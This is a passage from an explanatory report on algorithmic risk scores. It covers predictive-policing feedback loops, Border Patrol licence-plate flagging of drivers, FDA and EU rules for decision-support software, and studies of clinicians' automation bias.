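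Still, where people sell drugs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the records to be accurate, drug crime, relative to drug use, would have to be more than 50 times as common in the busiest area as in the random area. Isaac gives New York as an example of how strongly police priorities can affect such records. Arrests there for possessing marijuana in public rose 21-fold after the police changed strategy, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and marijuana use is very unlikely to have risen that much. The highest proportion of the arrests were in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

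### How arrests and patrols reinforce each other

New arrests can make the original imbalance look justified. Suppose districts A and B have equal drug use, but police have recorded 60 drug arrests in A and 40 in B. The city has ten patrols, and each makes one drug arrest a month wherever it goes. The table compares two ways of using the records to assign the patrols.

| | Patrols split in proportion to past arrests | All patrols sent to the district with more arrests |
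|---|---|---|
| Start | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| After 1 month | A 66, B 44 | A 70, B 40 |
| After 6 months | A 96, B 64 | A 120, B 40 |
| After 12 months | A 132, B 88 | A 180, B 40 |
| A's share after 12 months | 60% | 82% |

Under the first rule, A's share never falls to the correct 50%, because the patrols keep reproducing the old ratio. Under the second, A looks more dangerous every month, while B produces no new records to correct the mistake. PredPol's method resembled the second rule, since it sent officers to the squares with the highest predictions.

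Lum and Isaac tested for this effect by assuming that police had an extra 20% chance per day of discovering more crime in each targeted square. The software's predictions for those squares rose relative to the rest of the city. Adding crimes only to targeted squares was bound to raise their predictions, but the assumption is reasonable for an offence that police usually have to find for themselves. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told Oakland North that an officer sent to a flagged area might also feel obliged to find something there to justify the visit.

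### When the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically when this process gets out of control. In their model, an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle at an even split. The final split depends on the starting records and on luck. From a start of 60 and 40, A's share would most likely settle between 50% and 70%.

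If the crime rates differ even slightly, the patrols eventually all go to one district. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from B is:

(B's share of records × 11%) ÷ (B's share × 11% + A's share × 10%)

The next record has a 52.4% chance of coming from B when each district has half the records, and a 90.8% chance when B already has 90%. This chance is always slightly higher than B's current share of the records, so that share tends to keep rising towards 100%. An accurate system would send B only 52.4% of patrols.

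This can be extremely slow. If each district starts with 50 records, the same model still sends nearly 30% of patrols to A after 1.4 million recorded crimes. It is faster when the differences are larger and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using the Oakland figures, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Within 1,000 days, the simulated police sent almost all patrols to the busiest area instead of the randomly chosen one, although drug use justified sending only 61% there.

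Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because those records don't depend on where officers patrol. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives the busiest Oakland area about 66% of patrols, much closer to the correct 61%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug possession, which, unlike burglary, rarely have a victim who calls the police.

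That calculation wrongly assumes that people report crime equally everywhere. Isaac cites British research in which unemployed people, those on low incomes and most non-white groups were less likely to report crimes. In Milwaukee, 911 calls from minority neighbourhoods fell by an estimated 22,200 after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Software that relied on reports could therefore send too few patrols to people who need protection.

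### Correcting for where police patrol

Ensign and colleagues found that police can stop the runaway loop by leaving some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the data, with a larger share left out for districts that officers visit more often. In the example with ten patrols split 6 to 4, officers make six arrests in A and four in B in the first month. Police would keep each arrest from A in the data with a probability of 40%, which is B's share of patrols, and each arrest from B with a probability of 60%, which is A's share. On average this adds 2.4 records for each district, which matches their equal drug use.

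The same filter worked when the researchers applied it to PredPol's formula. They simulated a year 300 times, using the previous 180 days of records in each simulation. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. With it, the share varied around the correct level, though the predictions remained noisy. When the data also included residents' reports, the researchers filtered only the police discoveries.

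The correction needs some patrols in every district. If A gets them all, the filter discards every new record from A and has no new data on B. The correction also assumes that an officer is equally likely to detect a given offence in either district. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in A, the corrected data will still make A look worse. To remove that bias, a police force would have to record how it searches people as well as where it sends patrols.

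### Arrests in the Los Angeles experiment

Evidence from real patrols is more favourable to PredPol. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a randomised experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a crime analyst had chosen the boxes, and officers did not know which. The analysis covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

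Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. But police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts'. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's success in choosing places with more crime, and they compared arrests per 100 crimes.

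| Police division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. These figures are some evidence against the fear that officers will arrest people more readily just because software sent them somewhere. They also have an advantage over the Oakland study, which did not observe how officers behaved.

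But the experiment does not refute Lum and Isaac. Its algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not drug arrests. It also compared the software with analysts, so it could not detect a racial bias that both shared. Each division switched between the algorithm and analysts on randomly chosen days, which made the experiment poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months.

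Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and could not say whether the arrests themselves were biased. They warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police use the method on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders carried out this research, so they had an interest in a favourable result, but this warning goes against that interest.

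The benefit was also uncertain. At an average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Chicago's list of people at risk of being in a shooting

Chicago's police scored people instead of places. In 2013 they tested a list of 426 people a model had identified as most likely to be involved in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, found that those listed were no less likely to be shot or killed than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to find suspects. The programme grew to 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous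 four years got a score, even if acquitted, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. One version counted drug arrests. The police left scores unchanged for almost two and a half years. People whom officers warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again. One commander thought about 95% of those scored were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed only 16.3% as members. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

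### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* says the Home Office announced £115 million in January 2026 for PoliceAI, which will speed up the adoption of AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales. Much of this expansion has little to do with predicting crime. International Business Times UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes plans to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for other duties.

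Some police forces use AI to predict and prevent crime. *Policing and AI*, from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists crime hotspot prediction among current trials and applications, and Open Rights Group says London's Metropolitan Police uses "crime-predicting" technology. Hutchinson's *Fighting crime with code* (November 2026) reported that Bedfordshire's police were using AI to help prevent domestic abuse and child exploitation.

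The EU has banned some kinds of crime prediction, but British campaigners are still asking for a ban. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before police use any AI system and a traceable record of how each decision was made. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. Publishing regular audit results would help the watchdog show whether a system had merely learned where officers already patrolled.

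US police departments were initially enthusiastic about predictive policing, but several cities came to doubt it. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of police departments said they already used it and 70% expected to within five years. Oakland turned the technology down, and nearby Richmond and Milpitas dropped PredPol. Mic reports that Richmond's police found no evidence that PredPol worked, and that Burbank's stopped relying on it after a survey found very low morale, partly because of orders based on the predictions.

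The approach still has supporters. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* called the most transparent forms of predictive policing a natural extension of hot spot policing, which concentrates patrols where crime clusters and has strong evidence supporting it. The institute judged the results of other forms more mixed and urged police to confirm that the tools work. The Markup found that few independent studies of the software existed by 2021 because vendors had not released their raw data.

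Federal agents have also started using prediction. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial records to choose drivers for local police to pull over.

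## The US Border Patrol: flagging drivers whose journeys look like smuggling

The Border Patrol, part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), began building a system about ten years ago that flags drivers whose journeys look like smuggling. The fullest account is an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), which drew on interviews with eight former officials, thousands of pages of court and government documents, and group chats between federal agents and Texas deputies. Parts of the account are hard to check because the officials spoke anonymously and CBP would not describe how it uses the system.

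### From a licence plate to a roadside search

Roadside cameras photograph passing cars. Software reads each licence plate and stores it with its location, building a record of where the car has been. An algorithm flags cars according to where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. An agent can then inspect the record and send a tip to local police.

A local officer finds another reason to stop the car, such as speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocks the view. The officer questions the driver about the journey and tries to search the car. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops. "Wall" refers to keeping the federal tip separate from the official reason for the stop.

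In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer from South Carolina to Brownsville, on the Mexican border. He worked for a small company that takes furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. The Border Patrol told police in Kingsville, Texas, that the truck could contain contraband, and an officer stopped him for driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up nothing illegal.

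The officer arrested the driver anyway, on suspicion of money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. The driver's supervisor said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear the driver's name and recover the trailer.

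Tau and Burke found one of the Border Patrol's cameras in greater Phoenix, more than 120 miles from Mexico, and several around Detroit. The Border Patrol can also use a national network of plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through Flock Safety, a company that sells them to local police. A federal grant programme pays for some local police forces' plate readers and overtime, and in 2025 Congress allocated it $450 million over four years.

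### What counts as a suspicious journey

Officers have stopped people for driving on back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. According to a former CBP official, the agency studies plate records to learn vehicles' usual "patterns of life" and then looks for abnormal routes, including ones that seem to avoid checkpoints. In the group chats, agents and deputies often passed on tips based on little more than a quick trip to the border area and back.

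Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an odd route. It is also unclear how many signs a car must show before the software flags it, or how closely agents examine a flag before passing it on. CBP has worked to keep such details private. It told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records, and former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping criminal charges to avoid revealing where its hidden cameras were.

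CBP argued in Texas that releasing the records would help people avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide camera locations and the exact rules, since a smuggler who knew that the software flagged same-day returns could stay overnight. The argument is weak for error rates, because learning that one search in ten finds drugs would not help a smuggler choose a road.

### Why an unusual journey is weak evidence

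Smugglers make short trips to the border in rental cars, but so do salespeople, engineers and people visiting their parents. Most flags will be wrong, as with overdose scores, because smugglers are so rare among drivers.

In a hypothetical month, a million drivers use the roads near a stretch of border, and 100 of them are smuggling drugs. Among the smugglers, 80% make a quick return trip and 40% drive a rental car, compared with 4% of other drivers in each case.

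| Drivers | Smugglers | Others | Share who are smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Made a quick return trip | 80 | about 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Quick trip in a rental car, if the two signs are unrelated | 32 | about 1,600 | 2.0% |
| Quick trip in a rental car, if the two signs often go together | 32 | about 4,800 | 0.7% |

If rental cars are no more common on quick trips than on other journeys, adding the second sign makes a flag ten times as reliable, and police would stop 50 innocent drivers for each smuggler. But business travellers often fly in, rent a car and leave the next day. If 12% of the innocent drivers on quick trips are in rental cars, as the last row assumes, police would stop 150 innocent drivers for each smuggler. Agents who treat every extra oddity as independent evidence will therefore tend to be too confident that a driver is smuggling.

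The errors would also fall mostly on people whose regular travel fits the pattern. A courier who drives to Brownsville every week can match it on every trip, while someone who lives and works in Ohio may never match it. If agents refine their rules using past seizures, they will learn mainly about the roads they already watch, much as the simulated police did in Oakland.

### How often do the searches find drugs?

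CBP does not appear to have published any accuracy figures. A former Border Patrol agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Joel Babb, a Texas deputy who searched a flagged driver's truck in 2022 and found nothing, said this happens "nine times out of 10".

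The 85% figure is hard to believe for a rule based only on journeys. To reach it in the hypothetical example, the rule would have to flag the 32 smugglers and only about six of the 999,900 other drivers. Adding informants' tips or a driver's criminal history might bring the rate closer to 85%, but then the plate pattern would explain only part of the accuracy. The agent may also have counted any contraband, including small amounts for personal use. Babb's remark is just as uncertain, because it was offhand and may have covered searches unrelated to the Border Patrol.

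Court records can't show how often the programme flags the wrong drivers, because they leave out most of its mistakes. A search that finds drugs usually leads to a prosecution, but a driver whom police release after an empty search may never complain, so there may be no court record of the search.

Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to CBP's commissioner asking for the missing figures: the results of any accuracy tests, the number of flags, how often they led to stops or arrests, and how many later proved wrong. He set a deadline of 15 December 2025 and called on CBP to stop using the technology.

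Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many innocent people police search for each seizure, or whether the algorithm does better than an experienced agent's hunch. They also can't check whether it flags Latino drivers, or people who live near the border, more often than others who are equally unlikely to be smuggling. The total number of seizures wouldn't answer these questions, because 1,000 seizures could come from 1,200 stops or from a million.

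### The agency's case

CBP says that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, but it gave Tau and Burke no seizure totals to support this. It points out that the law allows the Border Patrol to operate anywhere in the United States, although the patrol works mainly within 100 miles of a border. Courts have generally allowed the authorities to record licence plates on public roads.

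A former official compared the system to a more advanced version of agents' long-standing practice of guessing which cars smugglers might use and finding a legal reason to stop them. The comparison has some merit, since software can be more consistent than a person and easier to check, as Burns argues about medical models. But this advantage depends on someone keeping the results of searches and letting an auditor see them. The software also puts far more people under suspicion, since an agent can watch one road while the cameras record millions of drivers.

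CBP says that "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs the readers, along with federal law and the Constitution. One of its written limits seems to have had little effect. A 2017 policy document said that agents would remove hidden cameras once an investigation ended or smuggling in the area stopped. When an AP photographer visited more than two dozen permitted sites in Arizona in October 2025, most of the hidden equipment was still there.

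### Travel alerts for local police

Local police can now find unusual journeys without a federal tip. Stanley (2026) writes in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that Flock was advertising alerts about "suspicious" travel patterns by July 2025. The company also offered to show which vehicles often appeared together. Some police forces now use a newer Flock system that can search plate records alongside arrest records, case files and data bought from commercial brokers.

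Stanley argues that police once used plate readers to investigate people they already suspected, but now use these tools to decide whom to suspect. This affects accuracy as well as privacy, because an alert system screens everyone on the road, including people against whom police have no prior evidence.

Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from Virginia, told Stanley about a stop during a road trip in September 2025. An officer accused her of staying too long in the left lane, then asked her to prove she had been in New Orleans. She showed him a leaflet from a whiskey museum. He relaxed and said her license plate had shown suspicious travel patterns and that he had doubted her story because his system had no sightings of her car in New Orleans.

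Knowles said the officer claimed to be from the FBI, but Stanley thinks the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol's programme, so it isn't clear whose software flagged her. Stanley's headline claim that such stops are increasing is plausible given how fast the tools have spread, but the only evidence offered for it is individual stories. The ACLU doesn't report how many stops there have been or how often Flock's alerts are wrong.

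### Challenges in court

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and judges disagree about whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a search. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that the amendment limits police searches of phone location histories held by technology companies. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes the first major sign of how that ruling could affect plate readers. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill threw out evidence in a methamphetamine trafficking case against Melisa Kyle because a deputy had searched Flock's records without a warrant.

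The deputy had entered "traffic violation" as a reason for the search, although he knew only that the car had a California plate, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). Hill held that drivers can reasonably expect freedom from "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance" in public. A federal judge in California had ruled the other way in September, finding that police need no warrant to query Flock.

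State courts are hearing similar arguments. On 2 October, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of more than 500 license plate readers, Menconi (2026) reports in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*. Civil rights groups in New York are trying to shut down a network of nearly 600, according to Tau (2026) in *Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans*.

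Hill's decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a deputy who looked up one car, not an algorithm. But if other judges adopt her reasoning, the Border Patrol's flags may be harder to defend than the deputy's search. Police normally apply for a warrant by explaining why they suspect a particular person. They could not do that for software that examines everyone's journeys to find a suspect.

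### When a traffic offence hides the flag

Alek Schott, the driver whose truck Babb searched, sells oilfield supplies. In March 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the border, met a female colleague and went with her to a business meeting. *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reports that his route and passenger led to a smuggling tip. Babb received the tip through a WhatsApp group from a man he knew only as "Kiki" and believed to work at a federal intelligence centre.

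Babb told Schott that he had drifted out of his lane, but Schott's dashcam showed that he hadn't. When Schott refused a search, deputies brought a drug-sniffing dog. The dog alerted, and the deputies searched the truck but found nothing illegal. They later wrote that they had found traces of drugs, although their body camera footage showed none. On 28 September 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable and awarded Schott $76.

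Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict rested on evidence that the traffic offence never happened and that the stop came from a county policy or custom. The verdict did not settle whether police may stop someone because an algorithm flagged their route, so Charles overstates the result in saying that the jury "struck down" the sheriff's programme. Under the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Whren v. United States*, a stop for a genuine traffic offence is lawful whatever the officer's real motive, so Schott would have had a much weaker case if he had touched the line.

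In practice, CBP's flags can determine who gets stopped, though CBP could fairly call them advisory, since an agent inspects the record and a local officer decides whether to stop the car. Babb testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". If almost any driver eventually breaks some rule, the traffic offence makes the stop legal but does little to explain why police chose that car. Babb also had little chance to weigh the tip properly, because he barely knew who had sent it.

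Officers have more freedom to disregard the flag once they have talked to the driver and searched the car. Knowles's officer did so when he saw the leaflet. But officers can also remain suspicious despite contrary evidence, as when Gutierrez Lugo was arrested over ordinary cash after a search found no drugs.

A driver who doesn't know about the flag can't explain the journey behind it or ask anyone to correct the record. Judges may not know about it either. Babb testified that his reports usually described such tips as "prior knowledge", which acknowledged a tip but revealed little about it. Schott's lawyers learned more because they recovered some of the messages that Babb had deleted from his phone. Most drivers have no lawsuit to help them obtain such records. Unless the officer tells the agents that the search found nothing, the software may flag the same courier on his next delivery.

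## Rules and checks meant to keep a score advisory

Judges set most of the limits on American police predictions, usually after a search has happened. For medical software, regulators have written rules in advance, on the assumption that a score does little harm if a qualified person can examine the reasons behind it and make their own decision.

### Four criteria for escaping device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant for diagnosing or treating disease. Makers of many devices must give the agency evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. As FDA (2026) explains in its current guidance, software for health professionals must meet four criteria to qualify:

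1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

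All four criteria concern what the software is *intended* to do. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but a company doesn't have to prove that doctors read it.

### How FDA changed its position on risk scores

The 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, not a recommendation, so such scores failed the third criterion. FDA reasoned that a professional is more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than a list of options. Its examples of regulated devices included software that identifies possible opioid addiction from medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data.

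FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency deleted the statement about risk scores without saying that scores now meet the third criterion. Software that gives a specific output still fails that criterion. But FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules (*enforcement discretion*) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

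The agency's examples include a score for future cardiovascular events and an estimate of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours would remain regulated, because a doctor would have too little time to check it.

The "only one option" test is hard to apply to a risk score because a patient at high risk of overdose might need naloxone, addiction treatment, a different dose or no change at all. National Law Review notes that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The agency's examples show that it will apply the policy to some scores anyway, but none of the examples involves opioids.

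The opioid-addiction example is also missing from the new list of devices. FDA removed another example from that list, a program that selects chemotherapy drugs, but added a similar program to its examples of exempt software. It added no such example for opioids, so developers have to guess whether opioid-addiction software is exempt. The change is easy to miss, and *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 guidance but still describes the deleted statement as FDA's position.

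### Does NarxCare meet the criteria?

FDA has not published a decision on NarxCare. The table applies the criteria to its Overdose Risk Score.

| Criterion | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, because the inputs are prescriptions, age and gender |
| Medical information | Probably met |
| Recommendations, not a specific output | Failed under the 2022 guidance; probably still failed in 2026, but FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
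| Basis open to independent review | Doubtful |

The fourth criterion matters most, because software that fails it can't benefit from enforcement discretion either. FDA recommends that companies describe their data, methods and validation results in plain language and identify any groups for which the software is untested or unreliable. It also recommends that the software flag missing data for users. Bamboo Health publishes its input weights and shows the factors behind each score. But its accuracy figures conflict, and NarxCare displays missing data in a way that looks like a score of zero.

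One of FDA's examples shows how the agency might weigh these points. FDA classes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, even though the maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because doctors can't tell which information the program used, which variables mattered most or whether the validation data were independent. NarxCare discloses more than this program does, so FDA could reasonably decide that it is or isn't a device.

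The 2026 revision improved the company's chances without any change to its product. FDA now accepts a summary of the "general approach" behind a recommendation, at a level of detail suited to the user. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who write for device companies, welcome this for companies that want to protect proprietary technology. But they also question whether FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can be dangerous without proper validation. FDA made the changes without asking for public comment.

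### The petitions against NarxCare

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit that works to remove barriers to pain and addiction treatment, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the center also asked for a warning letter to Bamboo Health, a mandatory recall and a notice telling clinicians not to use the scores. Lynn Webster, a senior fellow at the center, argued that doctors didn't know enough about the scores to overrule them.

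Bamboo Health replied that NarxCare was "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it made no clinical recommendations and only helped providers decide, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, called this "splitting hairs". The reply doesn't settle the legal question, because software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, and a company can't satisfy the fourth by saying its product recommends nothing.

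The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 because requests for enforcement action were "not within the scope" of the petition process. It did not rule on whether NarxCare was a device.

In spring 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum tried a different approach, petitioning FDA without directly asking for a recall. Awesome Capital's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), a repost of a Medscape article, reports that the group asked for a formal review of NarxCare's status, clear guidance on risk-scoring software and compulsory disclosure of algorithms. The petition drew more than 1,000 comments, but the 2026 guidance removed the passage that would have helped it most. FDA does not appear to have published a decision by late 2026, and NarxCare remains in use without FDA approval.

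Ben Zegarelli, a device lawyer, told Axios that a ruling against the company could conflict with state laws, since NarxCare operates through state-run databases. FDA might decide that the states should oversee NarxCare. The agency's device-software policy, which companies often use to argue that they need no approval, could also change again. FDA Law Blog's *CDRH’s FY 2027 Proposed Guidances* (2026) lists a planned draft revision.

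### Rules on discrimination and disclosure

Another federal rule applies whether or not FDA calls a score a device. Under 45 CFR 92.210, which the US health department issued in 2024, healthcare providers and insurers that receive its funding may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination these tools pose.

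Version 2 of the Overdose Risk Score uses age and gender, so a hospital should include it in this search. The search could easily miss the Narx Scores, which use neither. Yet the best evidence that Narx Scores are unfair concerns people with disabilities. The general ban still covers the Narx Scores, but a patient would struggle to prove discrimination without error rates by group. The rule also puts the duty on the hospital or pharmacy, not on the company that built the score.

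Federal rules for certified health records address secrecy more directly. Since January 2025, developers that supply predictive tools with their records, such as Epic's opioid score, have had to let users see 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its inputs, intended use and validation. When another company supplies the tool, as with NarxCare, the record developer must provide a place for the information but doesn't have to obtain it, so the rules don't guarantee that users can see it. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules.

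Even when applied in full, the rules require disclosure but not good performance, so a developer could publish a sensitivity of 7.8% and still comply. Neither rule covers police software or a health department's neighbourhood map.

### Europe's ban on some crime predictions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

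Chicago's list of likely shooters would be an obvious target for such a ban. But a police force could argue that the word "solely" exempts its list because an officer reviewed each score. Forecasts of places, such as PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban. Lawmakers also wrote in the Act's preamble that the ban does not affect tools that help customs officers locate narcotics, for example from known trafficking routes. A European copy of the Border Patrol's system might escape the ban if it scored routes, but would be harder to defend if it scored each driver's history.

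Some systems outside the ban count as "high-risk", including medical devices that need outside assessment and many police tools for assessing individuals. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for police uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for police uses and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices.

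### Do clinicians notice when a model is wrong?

The FDA's fourth criterion and the EU's oversight duties depend on people catching a computer's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

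Participants diagnosed some cases alone, some with a standard AI model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. A random half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
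|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations were meant to help people spot the biased models, but the reported 2.3-point improvement could be due to chance. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased.

These results suggest that bias affecting a minority of patients could cancel a model's benefit. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, the gains would disappear once the biased group reached about one patient in five, or about one in three if its predictions came with explanations.

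Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced.

Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The researchers gave one group advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

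None of these experiments involved an overdose score or a decision to withhold painkillers. A doctor checking for pneumonia can compare the model's answer with an X-ray and blood tests. No test can confirm that a patient will overdose next year, so errors in an overdose score may be even harder to catch. But clinicians can also ignore software, as doctors in Wisconsin did with most of an addiction screener's alerts. Requiring a human decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will correct bad warnings or act on good ones.

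### Why "not the sole justification" may change little

Bamboo Health's advice not to use a score as the sole justification for a decision is sensible but very easy to follow. A doctor follows it even if she refuses a prescription because of a score of 650 and a vague sense that the patient seems nervous. She could also follow it sincerely and still let the score affect how she interprets everything else.

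Reading the full record takes time. Awesome Capital reports that clinicians, pharmacists and other authorised users searched prescription databases 1.4 billion times in 2023, up from 61.5 million in 2014. If they spent three minutes reading the record each time, it would take 70 million hours a year, the working time of about 35,000 full-time staff. The FDA warns that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, although it is referring to emergencies rather than crowded clinics.

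The warning also does not reduce the fear of prosecution, which federal priorities may strengthen. According to FDA Law Blog, a Justice Department directive of 1 October 2026 lists healthcare fraud and illegal distribution of controlled substances as top priorities for corporate investigations. The directive applies to companies, including pharmacies and health systems, whose policies individual pharmacists follow.

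In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Daniel Wolfe on the Dangers of Algorithmic Prescriptions*, Wolfe accepts that Bamboo Health means the score only as a guide, but says many doctors use it as a pretext for cutting off pain medicine. He doesn't say how many, and a doctor who wants a pretext might find another. Still, nothing enforces the warning that the score is only a guide. Nobody has to record how much a score influenced a refusal, whereas the veterans' health system requires a team to document its review.

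### Which safeguards would help?

Buonora and colleagues propose actions for regulators, purchasers, clinicians, researchers and journals. They want the FDA to require evidence that a tool improves patients' outcomes, and to require that enough data be made public for outsiders to test it. If the FDA does not act, state governments have the most leverage because they sign the contracts. State and federal justice departments helped pay for NarxCare's rapid spread, and could have required proof that it worked as a condition of funding.

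**Independent validation before purchase** is meant to catch inaccurate scores. A state already holds prescription records and death certificates, so it could link them and test a score on its own residents. Such a test could have exposed how poorly version 1 of the Overdose Risk Score performed outside its training state. The state would need to repeat the test as the drug supply changed, and the results would not show whether refusing a prescription helps.

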